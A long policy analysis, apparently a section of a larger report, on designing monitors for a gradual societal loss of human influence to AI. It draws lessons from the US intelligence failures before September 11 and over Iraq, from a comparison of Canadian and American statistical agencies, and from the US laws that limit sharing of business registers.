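The detection formulas are theorems, so their results hold if the monitors are as independent as the formulas assume. Ting's findings are also theorems, about a game whose players may or may not resemble real agencies. Sagan's and Bunn's curves are calculations from assumed numbers, and Ghaffarzadegan's results come from a simulation. Only the Challenger decision and Marisam's examples are evidence about how real organisations behave, and none of those organisations was looking for a slow change across a whole society.

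To get better evidence about guards, Bunn proposed comparing how forces of different sizes perform in the exercises American nuclear facilities already hold, in which mock attackers try to break in. Researchers could test monitors in a similar way by giving three agencies 50 realistic sets of data that each hide a decline in human influence, mixed with others that contain no decline. If each agency missed 15 of the 50 (30%) and the misses were independent, all three should miss the same decline only once or twice. If they all missed the same five, they would probably share a blind spot, and the researchers could examine those five to find it. The sets with no decline would show how often each agency raises a false alarm.

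The test would have to specify how large a decline the agencies should be able to detect, because a monitor that reliably detects a ten-point fall in the labour share may miss a two-point fall. Nuclear regulators deal with the same problem by defining the size of attack that a facility must be able to defeat. Bunn describes their choice as inevitably political, because a higher standard reduces the risk to the public but costs more.

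Such a test would probably make the agencies look better than they are, because analysts who know they are being tested will look harder than usual. The researchers can also hide only the kinds of decline they have thought of. If the agencies have overlooked the same kind of decline as the researchers, they will all pass the test and still miss a real decline of that kind.

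## American intelligence before September 11 and before the Iraq war

The United States spreads its intelligence work over many agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) works mainly abroad, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) deals with threats at home, and several departments have their own analysts. In 2000 and 2001 the CIA, NSA and FBI all held information about two of the men who later took part in the attacks of September 11, but nobody combined it in time. In 2002 most of the agencies wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Agencies that work more closely together are less likely to leave related information uncombined, but they may be more likely to make the same mistake as each other.

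### Two hijackers the CIA knew about

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were two of the five men who crashed a plane into the Pentagon. In late 1999 the NSA learned from intercepted communications that a Khalid and a Nawaf would soon travel to Malaysia with other suspected members of al-Qaeda. The NSA's database also held information that identified Nawaf as Hazmi, but nobody asked the agency to look, according to *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of a report by the Justice Department's inspector general.

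The CIA identified Khalid and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a multiple-entry US visa. One morning in early January 2000, an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit drafted a message to tell the FBI about the visa. That afternoon a CIA desk officer added a note telling him to hold off for now, on the instructions of one of the unit's deputy chiefs. About three hours later, the same desk officer wrote in an internal cable to CIA stations that the FBI already had the travel documents. The inspector general found nothing to corroborate this. The agent asked about his draft again in mid-January, but it was never sent. Everyone involved later told investigators they didn't remember the draft.

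Two other FBI employees on loan to the unit also opened the draft, so FBI staff could read about the visa while FBI headquarters knew nothing of it. One of them said the unit received too many cables for one person to read, and his successor didn't think reading them all was his job.

The CIA also failed to put Mihdhar on the State Department's watchlist, which would have alerted embassies and border officials. He and Hazmi flew to Los Angeles on 15 January 2000. When a cable about Hazmi's flight arrived in March, several people in the Bin Laden unit opened it, but none acted. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, explains that CIA desk officers didn't follow a case from beginning to end as FBI agents did. The officer who had dealt with the Malaysian trip had moved to other work.

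The agencies had four more chances in 2001. In January, an informant whom the CIA and FBI shared picked out a man in a photograph from the meeting in Malaysia. He took the man to be Khallad, who had helped plan the recent bombing of the American warship Cole. This made Mihdhar look much more dangerous. The FBI was investigating the bombing, but its agent on the scene didn't speak the informant's languages, and the identification appeared only in internal CIA reports that the agent couldn't see.

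In May, a CIA official on loan to the FBI reread the old cables and concluded that "something bad was definitely up". But he was thinking about Southeast Asia and didn't check whether either man was in the United States. He later compared the CIA's approach to "zone defense", because it watched places, while the FBI followed individuals. Neither method works well for a person who moves between zones before anyone has opened a case on him.

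On 11 June, an FBI analyst showed photographs from Malaysia to the New York agents working on the Cole case. She had read NSA reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but restrictions on the reports prevented her from sharing their contents with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. The agents would have recognised the facility from their earlier work. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he later said that he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

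In August, another FBI analyst on loan to the CIA put the information together while reviewing the files, which a colleague had asked her to do in her free time. The immigration service told her on 22 August that Mihdhar was back in the country, and two days later both men were on the watchlist. But the FBI labelled its search "Routine", which gave the New York office 30 days to respond. An agent from the Cole case wanted to help, but a colleague told him that "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations, prevented it. The Commission concluded that this colleague had probably misunderstood the rules and that he could have joined the search. The FBI instead gave the search to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

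Separate mandates explain much of this. The foreign intelligence agencies watched for attacks abroad, and the domestic agencies waited for signs of terrorists already settled in the United States, so nobody was looking for foreigners coming to the country to attack it. In the terms used for monitoring human influence, the plot was a cross-domain signal. But some mistakes happened within a single agency, including the CIA's failure to act on the March cable and the FBI's misreading of its own rules. Merging the two agencies wouldn't necessarily have prevented those. In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart counts 11 missed opportunities at the CIA and 12 at the FBI.

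In *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the Commission quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark about Pearl Harbor that relevant signals are much easier to separate from irrelevant ones after the event. The Commission thought that even a vigorous search for Mihdhar and Hazmi from late August would have needed luck. Still, both men were using their real names, and officials could have detained them over their immigration status.

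### The agencies that agreed about Iraq

In October 2002, after about three weeks' work, the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, or joint assessment, of Iraq's weapons. It gave great weight to high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most of the agencies believed that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

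Part of the evidence came from a single mistake. In August 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency compared Iraq's tubes with those in a centrifuge designed by the engineer Gernot Zippe, and gave the walls of Zippe's tubes as 2.8 mm thick, much like Iraq's. They were actually about 1 mm thick, which was public knowledge. An article from Brookings, a research institute, recounts that the wrong figure was still used in the 2002 estimate. Any agencies that relied on the comparison were therefore relying on the same measurement.

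The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons had a similar weakness. It rested largely on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence handled. American analysts read many reports of what he said but had little chance to question him. He later admitted that he had made the story up. The wrong measurement and Curveball's story both caused common-mode failures.

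Shared sources can't be the whole explanation, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), another research institute, compared the estimate with earlier intelligence reports and found that the ones from before 2002 were generally accurate and cautious, especially about Iraq's nuclear programme. The judgements then changed sharply in the October estimate. Haste, political pressure or fear of missing another attack may have made analysts more willing to believe weak evidence.

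Two groups of experts doubted that the tubes were for Iraq's nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which had some of the government's best centrifuge specialists, thought this use unlikely. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) thought Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that the available information had pointed to rockets.

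The Energy Department still agreed with the estimate's broader conclusion that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, which only INR disputed. A count of the agencies would therefore have shown almost complete agreement, even though the Energy Department, which knew most about centrifuges, rejected the most important physical evidence.

### What happened to the dissents

The classified estimate recorded both objections and gave INR's view its own text box. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that President George W. Bush also received a one-page summary noting that the Energy Department and INR dissented on the tubes. So the agencies did not hide the dispute from the person who would decide whether to go to war.

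The public learned much less. An earlier analysis by the Carnegie Endowment found that the unclassified version did not mention the dissents of the Energy Department, INR and the Air Force, and used phrases such as "most analysts believe" where agencies disagreed. It also removed signs of doubt. The classified version said "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical weapons, while the unclassified version stated this as fact.

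An objection could also disappear when officials reused the intelligence. INR had doubted reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Africa. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that some later documents dropped this dissent, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration. People who read only those documents would have had no reason to suspect any disagreement.

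Publicity gave people outside government a reason to question the evidence about the tubes, though it didn't prevent the war. When senior officials first spoke about the tubes in September 2002, they gave no hint of disagreement. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a private research group, reports that it then revealed that well-qualified analysts objected. The administration had to admit this but tried to discredit the objectors. Several government analysts said they were under pressure to stay silent in public.

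### The reforms of 2004 and their critics

After September 11, the 9/11 Commission recommended greater unity in American intelligence. Its *How to Do It?* argues that in each missed opportunity nobody was in charge of the whole case, with the power to draw information from any agency, assign tasks and make sure they were done. The Commission proposed a National Intelligence Director above all the agencies and a National Counterterrorism Center that would combine foreign and domestic intelligence and plan joint operations. If the NSA again learned of a suspect's trip to Malaysia, the centre would assign tasks to the CIA, the border authorities and the FBI and check their progress.

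The Commission also complained about duplication. By 2004 four large units were analysing terrorism and the FBI was building up another, although there were too few skilled analysts and linguists to staff them all. It wanted the new centre to absorb many of the analysts at the CIA and the Defense Department. This is a serious argument against having several monitors, because if 40 experts are split among four offices, each office may be too weak to do good work. The Commission admitted that its plan could concentrate too much power in one place. Congress adopted much of the plan in December 2004, creating a Director of National Intelligence and the counterterrorism centre.

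Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book about the reforms, thought the Commission had drawn the wrong conclusion from an attack that was very hard to foresee. He argued that agencies with different cultures and methods produce competing views, and that central control would reduce this variety. Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor, compared unified agencies with redundant ones and argued that the reformers had paid too little attention to the benefits of redundancy, including competition and a second chance to catch an error.

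The Mihdhar and Hazmi case supports the Commission's argument for sharing information and making someone responsible for following it up. It gives little reason to reduce the number of independent analysts, since more competing analysts would have done no harm if they had all seen the visa. The Iraq estimate supports Posner and O'Connell's argument for keeping rival analysts, because the doubts about the tubes came from departments that had their own. But it also shows that rivals who rely on the same bad measurement can still agree on a mistake.

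Later reviews found that the reforms had helped but left problems. In *Terrorism*, a chapter of its 2005 report, a presidential commission on weapons intelligence credited the agencies with "significant strides" against terrorism, but found much still to do before they used their limited resources efficiently. After a passenger tried to blow up a flight to Detroit in December 2009, a White House review found that analysts at the CIA and the counterterrorism centre had access to enough information to potentially uncover the plot, but hadn't connected it.

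### Cuts to the central office

The Director's office has since shrunk from about 2,000 employees in January 2025 to about 1,300 by mid-June 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director, had called it bloated and politicised, as TRT World's *Gabbard mass culls US intel office workforce by 40%* reports. Her acting successor, Bill Pulte, finished a fourth round of layoffs in July, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed limiting the office to 650 full-time staff. Leading Democrats agreed there was room for some cuts but warned that further large ones could endanger the office's mission.

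The cuts largely spared the counterterrorism centre, which pools information about terrorists. They fell heavily on the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments of the kind that went wrong over Iraq. The Spokesman-Review reports that about 20 of the council's staff left or lost their posts, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe.

Borrowed staff made the office easy to shrink. Within days of taking over, Pulte dismissed six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. But borrowed staff may also be easier to get back than dismissed staff, because they still work for the government. Jay Clayton, who became Director in August 2026, was asking some former staff to return by November, according to NBC News reporting cited in Political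 Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). A hub that borrows its experts from the network should expect both effects.

Critics have also questioned whether the central office protects analysts from politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes John Sipher, a former CIA station chief who wants to dismantle the office, as calling it "another perch from which intelligence can be politicized". A central office gives a president one place to apply pressure, but abolishing it wouldn't remove that pressure, since presidents also appoint the heads of the largest agencies.

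### Pool the data, keep the judgements separate and publish dissent

A monitor of human influence could avoid some of both failures by pooling data, keeping the agencies' judgements separate and publishing dissent. Pooling would let someone search labour, media and court data together. Access alone wouldn't be enough, as the FBI staff at the CIA found, so the monitor would also have to assign a named person to follow each worrying sign. It should also record the source of every figure. Anyone who had traced the 2.8 mm measurement to its source could have compared it with Zippe's published design.

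Separate judgements matter most when one agency knows far more about the evidence than the others. Suppose a joint report states that most agencies see no loss of human influence over hiring, but the labour statisticians disagree because they have found that software now rejects most applicants before a person reads their forms. Readers need to know who disagrees and why, since three agencies that know little about hiring shouldn't outvote the statisticians.

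The dissent also has to appear in the summary, because that is the part most politicians and journalists read. But a minister who dislikes a warning can then quote the one agency that disagrees with it. Printing each side's evidence would help readers judge whether the objection is well founded.

The comparison with intelligence is limited because intelligence agencies keep most of their work secret, so outsiders can seldom correct it. When the National Security Archive, a private research group, requested the Iraq estimate, the CIA released text on only 14 of its 93 pages (National Security Archive 2004). A monitor of human influence could publish most of its methods and results, so outside engineers or economists could catch mistakes without relying on leaks.

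Terrorists and governments with secret weapons programmes also hide their activities on purpose, while most changes in wages, media and law-making happen without anyone trying to conceal them. Some companies and governments might hide how many decisions they leave to AI, but interpreting evidence would usually be harder for the monitor than finding it. The monitor would also have fewer chances to learn from its mistakes. The September 11 attacks and the failure to find Iraqi weapons led to official inquiries, whereas a slow loss of human influence might never produce an event that forces anyone to ask what the monitor missed.

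## One statistical office or many: Canada and the United States

Official statisticians would supply much of the evidence on human influence over the economy, including the labour share. Canada produces nearly all of its official statistics in one office, while more than 100 American agencies, units and programmes do statistical work. The two countries measure much the same things, from unemployment to crime, so they offer a fairly direct comparison of one monitor with many.

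### One chief or thirteen agencies

Statistics Canada has one governing law, one budget and one head, the Chief Statistician. Parliament began to centralise the country's statistical work in 1918 and passed the present Statistics Act in 1971. The office answers to the Minister of Industry, but it also covers health, education and justice. Statistics Canada's *2026-27 Departmental Plan* (2026) sets out spending of C$1.06 billion and 7,293 full-time posts. Both figures are unusually high because Canada's five-yearly census falls in 2026. In 2024–25 the office spent C$734 million and had 6,760 posts.

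The American government recognises 16 statistical agencies and units, according to its website *The Federal Statistical System*. Statistics is the main job of 13 of them, known as the principal agencies, which belong to nine departments and two independent bodies. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association, give staff numbers for ten:

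| Agency | Main subject | Staff in 2026 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Population, households and businesses | 10,683 | −19% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) | Jobs, wages and prices | 1,846 | −20% |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service | Farming | 484 | −40% |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) | GDP and the national accounts | 374 | −21% |
| National Center for Health Statistics | Health | 368 | −18% |
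| Energy Information Administration | Energy | 246 | −34% |
| Economic Research Service | Farm and food economics | 193 | −33% |
| Bureau of Transportation Statistics | Transport | 48 | −36% |
| Former research and statistics office of the Social Security Administration | Pensions and benefits | 22 | −69% |
| National Center for Education Statistics | Education | 12 | −88% |

Three-quarters of these roughly 14,300 people work for the Census Bureau, so the American system has one office larger than Statistics Canada and many much smaller ones. Congress funds each agency separately. The main appropriation for the Bureau of Labor Statistics was $636 million in 2025. The Census Project's *White House Releases Initial Details of Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Proposal* (2026) reports that the White House requested $1.72 billion for 2027 for the account that pays for the Census Bureau's censuses. Pierson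 and colleagues calculate that the combined budgets of nine agencies bought 19% less in 2026 than in 2009.

The United States also has a chief statistician, but the job is very different from Canada's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Chief Statistician of the United States* (2026), the post is in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, and the law reserves it for "a trained and experienced professional statistician". The chief statistician chairs a council of agency heads and develops directives on definitions and standards, which the agencies should follow. OMB also approves the agencies' surveys.

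In *Statistical Agencies* (1996), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates the US government's work for Congress, compares the American and Canadian chief statisticians. The American one produces no statistics and can't move staff or money from one agency to another. The Canadian one runs the office that produces Canada's statistics, controls its budget and has the rank of a deputy minister.

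The post of U.S. chief statistician changed hands twice in about six months. Mark Calabria, who took over in July 2025, already worked as an economist at OMB and at a consumer finance agency, according to FedScoop. The Census Project's *New U.S. Chief Statistician is Stuart Levenbach* (2026) reports that his successor kept his existing OMB job covering natural resources, energy, science and water. In 1996, GAO described the post as a career position rather than a political appointment, and counted this as a protection against interference. The Spokesman-Review describes the recent holders as political appointees with other full-time jobs. Even without interference, a part-time head has little time to notice that two agencies' figures are inconsistent.

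### Agreeing on definitions

Statistics Canada can choose a definition once and use it throughout its work. GAO gives the example of business data, which Statistics Canada can collect in a form that suits both its regular reports on business performance and its calculation of GDP. American agencies usually negotiate shared definitions in working groups, although OMB can impose one.

OMB's standard for data on race and ethnicity shows how long this can take. OMB revised the 1997 standard in 2024. In March 2026 it gave agencies another year, until March 2027, just to submit their plans for adopting the revision. Meanwhile, the Census Bureau will keep using the 1997 categories in its American Community Survey. If health statisticians switched first, they could count deaths in a newly defined group but couldn't calculate its death rate without a matching population figure from the Census Bureau.

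But OMB itself granted the delay, and the head of a single office could have postponed the change too. Statistical agencies can also agree on a definition without merging. The United States, Canada and Mexico all classify firms with the North American Industry Classification System, which three separate governments maintain. The bodies that measure business use of AI could agree in the same way on what counts as use.

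### Measuring something new

Canada's chief statistician has a single budget and so can move people to a new subject without asking another department to give up money. Other departments can also pay Statistics Canada for a survey if they accept that it will publish the results. The office expects to earn C$120 million from its paid work in 2026–27.

For that year it plans to relaunch its technology surveys and begin new studies of AI adoption and readiness, to measure the effects on businesses, households and governments. In the United States, the Census Bureau was quick to ask firms about AI, though its first question was flawed. Neither example shows which system is faster, since a centralised office could also have had a suitable survey already running.

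The two countries would differ more on a subject that belongs to no department. Canada's chief statistician told GAO that his office was well prepared for such subjects. If he wanted a regular report on human influence that combined wages, court decisions and household surveys, he could assign a team from the divisions that already handle each. An American chief statistician would have to persuade agencies in several departments, each with its own budget and superiors. But Canada's decision to produce the report would also depend heavily on whether one person thought the subject mattered.

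### Working beside the people who use the figures

Defenders of the American system argue that statisticians do better work inside the department that deals with their subject. Sally Katzen, who ran the part of OMB that oversees statistics, told Congress in 1996 that people who collect agricultural, energy or health statistics within the relevant department know the issues and where data are needed. For example, a farm statistician in the Agriculture Department may hear about a new crop disease from a colleague before it appears in any survey.

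Statistics Canada tries to get the same knowledge by consulting other departments. Its agriculture division, for example, works closely with agriculture ministry staff on what data they need. This probably works well for a large ministry with clear requests, but may work less well for a small programme that has to compete for the statisticians' time.

An agency inside a department is also subject to the department's plans. The US Agriculture Department is moving many posts at its statistics service from Washington to St. Louis, and the service has lost nearly 40% of its staff since 2024. In February 2026 Reuters reported that the service's final estimate of the 2025 corn area differed substantially from its earlier ones. Commentators suggested staff cuts as one cause, along with the weather, farmers' changing plans and fewer replies to surveys.

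Only 38% of farmers answered the service's March 2026 survey of planting plans, a record low that the chair of its statistics board attributed to a lack of trust. The service's closeness to the department hasn't kept farmers willing to reply. But the response rate for the main American survey of unemployment also fell to a record low, 64%, in November 2025, and Statistics Canada reports declining response rates too, so neither arrangement offers an obvious solution.

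### What one bad decision can damage

The 13 principal US statistical agencies have different laws and departments but the same president, so they can fail together. A bad decision within one agency might leave the others intact, but a decision by the administration can weaken them all. All 13 have lost staff since January 2025, according to Pierson and colleagues, largely because the administration dismissed newer employees and offered buyouts across the government.

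The separation of the US agencies did affect how the damage spread. The Census Bureau lost about a fifth of its staff, whereas the education statistics agency fell from about 100 people to three in March 2025 and had only 12 by July 2026. Congress had approved about $315 million for the education agency in 2025, but its department and OMB agreed to spend $154 million. The American Statistical Association tracks 74 education studies, projects and data tools. Of these, 25 have stopped, and another agency has taken over only three. The principal agencies mostly cover different subjects, so there was seldom another one to carry on the work.

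In Canada, budget cuts will remove about 900 posts by 2028–29, when the annual saving should reach C$96 million. Statistics Canada plans to reduce the frequency or detail of some data it considers less relevant to Canadians. A chief statistician could use this freedom to protect a subject like education by moving staff from elsewhere, but could also easily cut minor subjects. A new series on human influence would probably count as minor.

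When statistics are centralised, one mistake can also affect everything that depends on them. In 2010 the Canadian government made the long census questionnaire voluntary, and the chief statistician resigned. Researchers in many fields had weaker data on small communities until the compulsory version returned in 2016.

But American agencies are less separate than they look on an organisation chart. BLS calculates the unemployment rate from a survey that it pays the Census Bureau to carry out, and BEA calculates GDP largely from figures that other agencies collect. If the Census Bureau's interviewers had to stop work, BLS couldn't produce its usual unemployment rate, however well its own staff did their jobs. Because one agency's work depends on another's, a count of agencies overstates how many independent checks the country has on its most important numbers.

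### Which system produces better statistics?

Hardly any evidence isolates the effect of centralisation. GAO stated that its 1996 comparison did not evaluate the effectiveness of either system. Its claims about the advantages of a single office, such as efficiency and fewer gaps, come mainly from Canada's own chief statistician. GAO's *Statistical Agencies* (1995) judged four American agencies against guidelines from the National Academy of Sciences but did not assess Statistics Canada against them.

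The reporting burden on Canadian businesses fell by 66% between 1978 and 1995. Officials at Statistics Canada said a major reason was access to tax records, which let the office look up information it would otherwise have asked businesses for. A government with many statistical agencies could also give them access to tax records if it changed the law, so the reduction is better evidence for sharing records than for having one office.

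Centralisation also did not clearly save money. Statistics Canada's 1996–97 budget was about US$12 per Canadian, while the American government spent about US$10 per person on all its statistical work in 1995. Canada looks more expensive partly because its figure covers a census year and the American one doesn't. Small countries also pay more per person for equally precise surveys, because they need samples almost as large as those of big countries. The United States can spread the cost of an unemployment survey over about nine times as many people as Canada can.

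Figures on trust are also hard to compare. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the share of US adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. The US system was decentralised throughout that period, so its structure can't by itself explain the fall. Statistics Canada reports that 92% of users were satisfied with its information in 2024–25, but people who use statistics may think better of them than the general public does.

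The countries also differ in ways that affect how hard the work is. When GAO made its comparison, the United States had nearly 10,000 domestic banks and Canada had six. Canada's cabinet could give its statisticians one set of instructions, while American agencies answered to the president and several congressional committees. A better test would follow the same statistics before and after a country merged its offices, and compare them with statistics that the merger didn't affect.

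### Why the American agencies haven't merged

Americans have debated merging their statistical agencies for decades, but past commissions generally recommended better coordination instead. One that President Carter appointed reported in 1980 that the government's statistical policy staff was too small to coordinate the system. Janet Norwood, a former head of BLS, proposed combining three agencies with OMB's coordinating office in her 1995 book *Organizing to Count*, though she also traced the scattered system partly to Americans' opposition to centralised federal power.

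In 1996 Congress considered a bill to combine the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics in a Federal Statistical Service. *Government Statistics* (1996), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), pointed out that the bill wouldn't specifically remove the legal limits on sharing data. Congress would have had to accept the disruption of a merger without being sure that the agencies could share data, which was the main benefit. A Senate subcommittee was still asking about consolidation the next year, when Stevens testified for GAO (*Statistical Agencies*, 1997), but the three agencies stayed separate.

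No one has shown exactly why these proposals fail. One likely reason is that different congressional committees oversee the Labor and Commerce departments, and a merger would require one committee to give up BLS. Departments may also fear losing statisticians who understand their needs. A merger is also easy to postpone because it requires money and staff time immediately, while any savings would come later.

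The Trump administration revived the idea in its 2026 budget, which would have moved BLS to the Commerce Department, where the Census Bureau and BEA already are. Axios' *Trump cuts threaten jobs, inflation data collection* (2025) reports that former officials saw some merit in combining the three. But the same budget would have cut BLS funding by 8%, which gave the agency's supporters a reason to distrust the plan. The Census Project's *Department of Commerce Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Census Budget Details* (2025) found no timeline or process for the move. C2ER's *Proposed Federal Budget Signals Cuts to Core Economic Data Capacity* (2025) notes that BLS already shares a site with the other two, so much of the remaining change would be in who controls it.

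Congress gave BLS slightly more money for 2026 instead of making the proposed cut. The White House repeated the proposal in April 2026, and BLS was still part of the Labor Department in late July.

Events in 2025 and 2026 have strengthened the argument against a single point of control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau and BEA from adding small random changes to published data to protect the identities of people and firms. The agencies may still use broader categories or withhold figures, but data users fear that the order will reduce the information available on small areas. The order doesn't apply to BLS, but it could have if BLS had already moved to the Commerce Department.

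*Trump taps career staffer to lead statistics agency whose chief he fired* (Gurley and Ackerman) describes Trump's firing of the BLS commissioner after a weak jobs report in August 2025. A merged agency would also have had a single head at that time. Separate heads give only modest protection, because a president can replace more than one of them. But each replacement is another public act that Congress and the press can question.

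Stronger coordination could bring some of Canada's advantages without putting one person in charge of all statistics. The United States has given this approach little chance to work. James Bonnen, a professor at Michigan State University, told Congress in 1996 that the government's spending on statistics had grown about 19-fold since 1947 after inflation, while the chief statistician's professional staff had fallen from about 65 to five. In 2025 the American Statistical Association still judged the chief statistician's office short of staff and money. A staff of five can send 13 agencies a common definition of AI use, but would struggle to check that they all apply it the same way.

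## Laws that keep agencies from pooling data: the two American business registers

Even when agencies agree on definitions, the law may stop them from comparing their records. The US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) each keep a register of American businesses. They use these registers to choose which firms to survey and to turn the answers into national figures, so a gap in a register can distort statistics on jobs, output and prices. The two bureaus can't fully compare their registers, mainly because a law keeps tax returns confidential.

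### Two lists of the same businesses

The Census Bureau builds its register mainly from tax filings, including the quarterly payroll form that employers send to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It also surveys companies to learn which workplaces belong to them. BLS gets its list from state governments, which collect unemployment insurance payments from employers. BLS also asks firms with several workplaces to report on each one.

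*A Comparison for the Business Registers* (Foster, Elvery and colleagues, 2005) examined the BLS and Census Bureau lists and their uses, and *An Analysis of Key Differences in Micro Data* (Foster, Fairman and colleagues) later compared individual records. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (Cao, Hyatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that both lists had about 6.5 million private workplaces with employees in the early 2000s, but by 2023 BLS had 9.2 million and the Census Bureau about 7.5 million. Yet the Census Bureau counts up to 5% more employees, so the gap arises at least partly because BLS divides workers among more and smaller workplaces.

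Cao and colleagues linked the two sets of records for 2004 to 2016 to see where the gap came from. Slightly over half of its growth came from firms that appear on only one list. The BLS list gained far more of these than the Census Bureau's, apparently because of households that employ a carer for an elderly or disabled person. Such a household reports the carer's pay with its income tax return instead of on the payroll form, so the Census Bureau leaves it out. But it may also pay unemployment insurance, which puts it on the BLS list. In the industry that covers this work, 539,000 workplaces appeared only on the BLS list in 2016 and 6,000 only on the Census Bureau's. Sharing data wouldn't close this part of the gap, because the bureaus would still have to decide whether a household that employs a carer counts as a business.

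Nearly all the rest came from firms that both bureaus list but describe differently. The Census Bureau recorded 167,000 firms as having a single workplace in 2016, while the BLS list had 621,000 workplaces for the same firms. A software company may have to register for unemployment insurance in every state where it has staff, which could explain some of the extra workplaces. The Census Bureau also surveys small companies less often than large ones, so it may be slow to learn that a small firm has opened a second branch. If the bureaus could compare their lists firm by firm, they could ask each firm which list was right.

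### What the differences do to economic statistics

*Data Synchronization* (2023), a brief from the American Economic Association (AEA), gives the example of semiconductor manufacturing, to which Congress committed $52 billion in 2022. For 2021 the Census Bureau counted 781 workplaces and about 95,400 employees in the industry, while BLS counted 1,912 workplaces and about 185,000 employees. The two agencies also disagreed about whether the industry was shrinking, since employment between 2018 and 2021 fell slightly in the Census Bureau's figures but rose in those of BLS. The AEA was campaigning to change the law and may have chosen an unusually bad case.

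The problem gets worse when statisticians combine the two sources. The government measures an industry's productivity by dividing output from Census Bureau surveys by hours worked from BLS surveys. By one estimate that the AEA cites, the bureaus may put the same workplace in different industries as much as 30% of the time.

The same mismatch could distort the labour share, one of the main proposed indicators of human influence. Suppose an industry has ten identical factories, each of which adds $20 million of value and pays $10 million in wages, so the true labour share is 50%. If the Census Bureau puts all ten factories in the industry but BLS puts three elsewhere, combining Census value added with BLS wages gives $200 million of value and only $70 million of wages, or a labour share of 35%. The missing wages would be counted in other industries, so the national figure could still be right,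 but a monitor would need accurate industry figures to find where AI is replacing people.

Estimates of a policy's effects can also depend on which register is used. Cao and colleagues modelled a tax on firing workers equal to a year's wages. Output fell by 5.0% with the BLS distribution of workplace sizes and by 3.7%, about a quarter less, with the Census Bureau's. The model is deliberately simple, so neither figure is a forecast.

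A single list would remove these contradictions, but it would also remove a useful check. If the United States had only the Census Bureau's register, the half a million households with carers would be missing, and there would be no second count to reveal the gap. The bureaus could keep most of the benefit of overlap by collecting their records separately and then comparing them.

### The law, step by step

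Title 13 of the U.S. Code, the census law, requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential and use them only for statistics. Employees who reveal them can go to prison. One section, *Providing Business Data to Designated Statistical Agencies*, makes an exception that allows the Census Bureau to give business data to BLS and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP. The agencies must need the data for an authorised statistical purpose and sign a written agreement.

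Tax records have stricter rules. Under section 6103 of the tax code, nobody may see a tax return unless a statute allows it, and the National Academies' *Improving Business Statistics Through Interagency Data Sharing* (2006) notes that this applies even inside the IRS. Under the exceptions for statistics in subsection (j), the Census Bureau may see certain tax information on all businesses, BEA only on corporations, and BLS on none, as the Treasury Department's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2022 Revenue Proposals* (2021) explains.

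In 2002 Congress passed the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which allows the three agencies to share business records. Its stated reasons, now in 44 U.S.C. § 3575, included helping the agencies classify firms consistently and correct faulty reports quickly. Under 44 U.S.C. § 3576, only authorised people may see identifiable records, and they may use them only for statistics. They face the same penalties as the staff of the agency that collected the records. If firms were legally required to answer a survey and were not told that agencies might share their answers, the agency must announce its plan to share them and allow at least 60 days for comment.

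However, the 2002 act didn't amend section 6103, which made much of the permission useless. Suppose the Census Bureau learns a bakery's name and address from a tax form and the location of its second shop from a survey. Once it combines them in one entry, BLS may not see any of that entry because it contains tax information. The Treasury Department described the two kinds of data in the register as "inextricably comingled".

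Data can move more easily in the other direction. BLS gives the Census Bureau its industry codes, so Census staff can check their own classification against them, but BLS staff can't check theirs against the Census Bureau's. Since November 2012, the bureaus have also exchanged selected data on companies with several workplaces, according to the Census Bureau's *Improving the Business Register through Data-Sharing* (2014). The states also send unemployment insurance records to a Census Bureau programme that links employers with their workers. Cao and colleagues could compare the lists only because of that programme.

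Congress has had several chances to amend the tax code. ITIF (2012), a technology policy think tank, supported a bill that would have opened the Census Bureau's register to BLS and BEA. The Treasury Department proposed a narrower change in its budget plans for 2022, 2023 and 2024. U.S. Congress' *H.R. 10546* (2024), a bill from Representative Don Beyer, would have given BLS the names, addresses, industries, sales, number of employees and total wages of businesses. Beyer introduced it on 20 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

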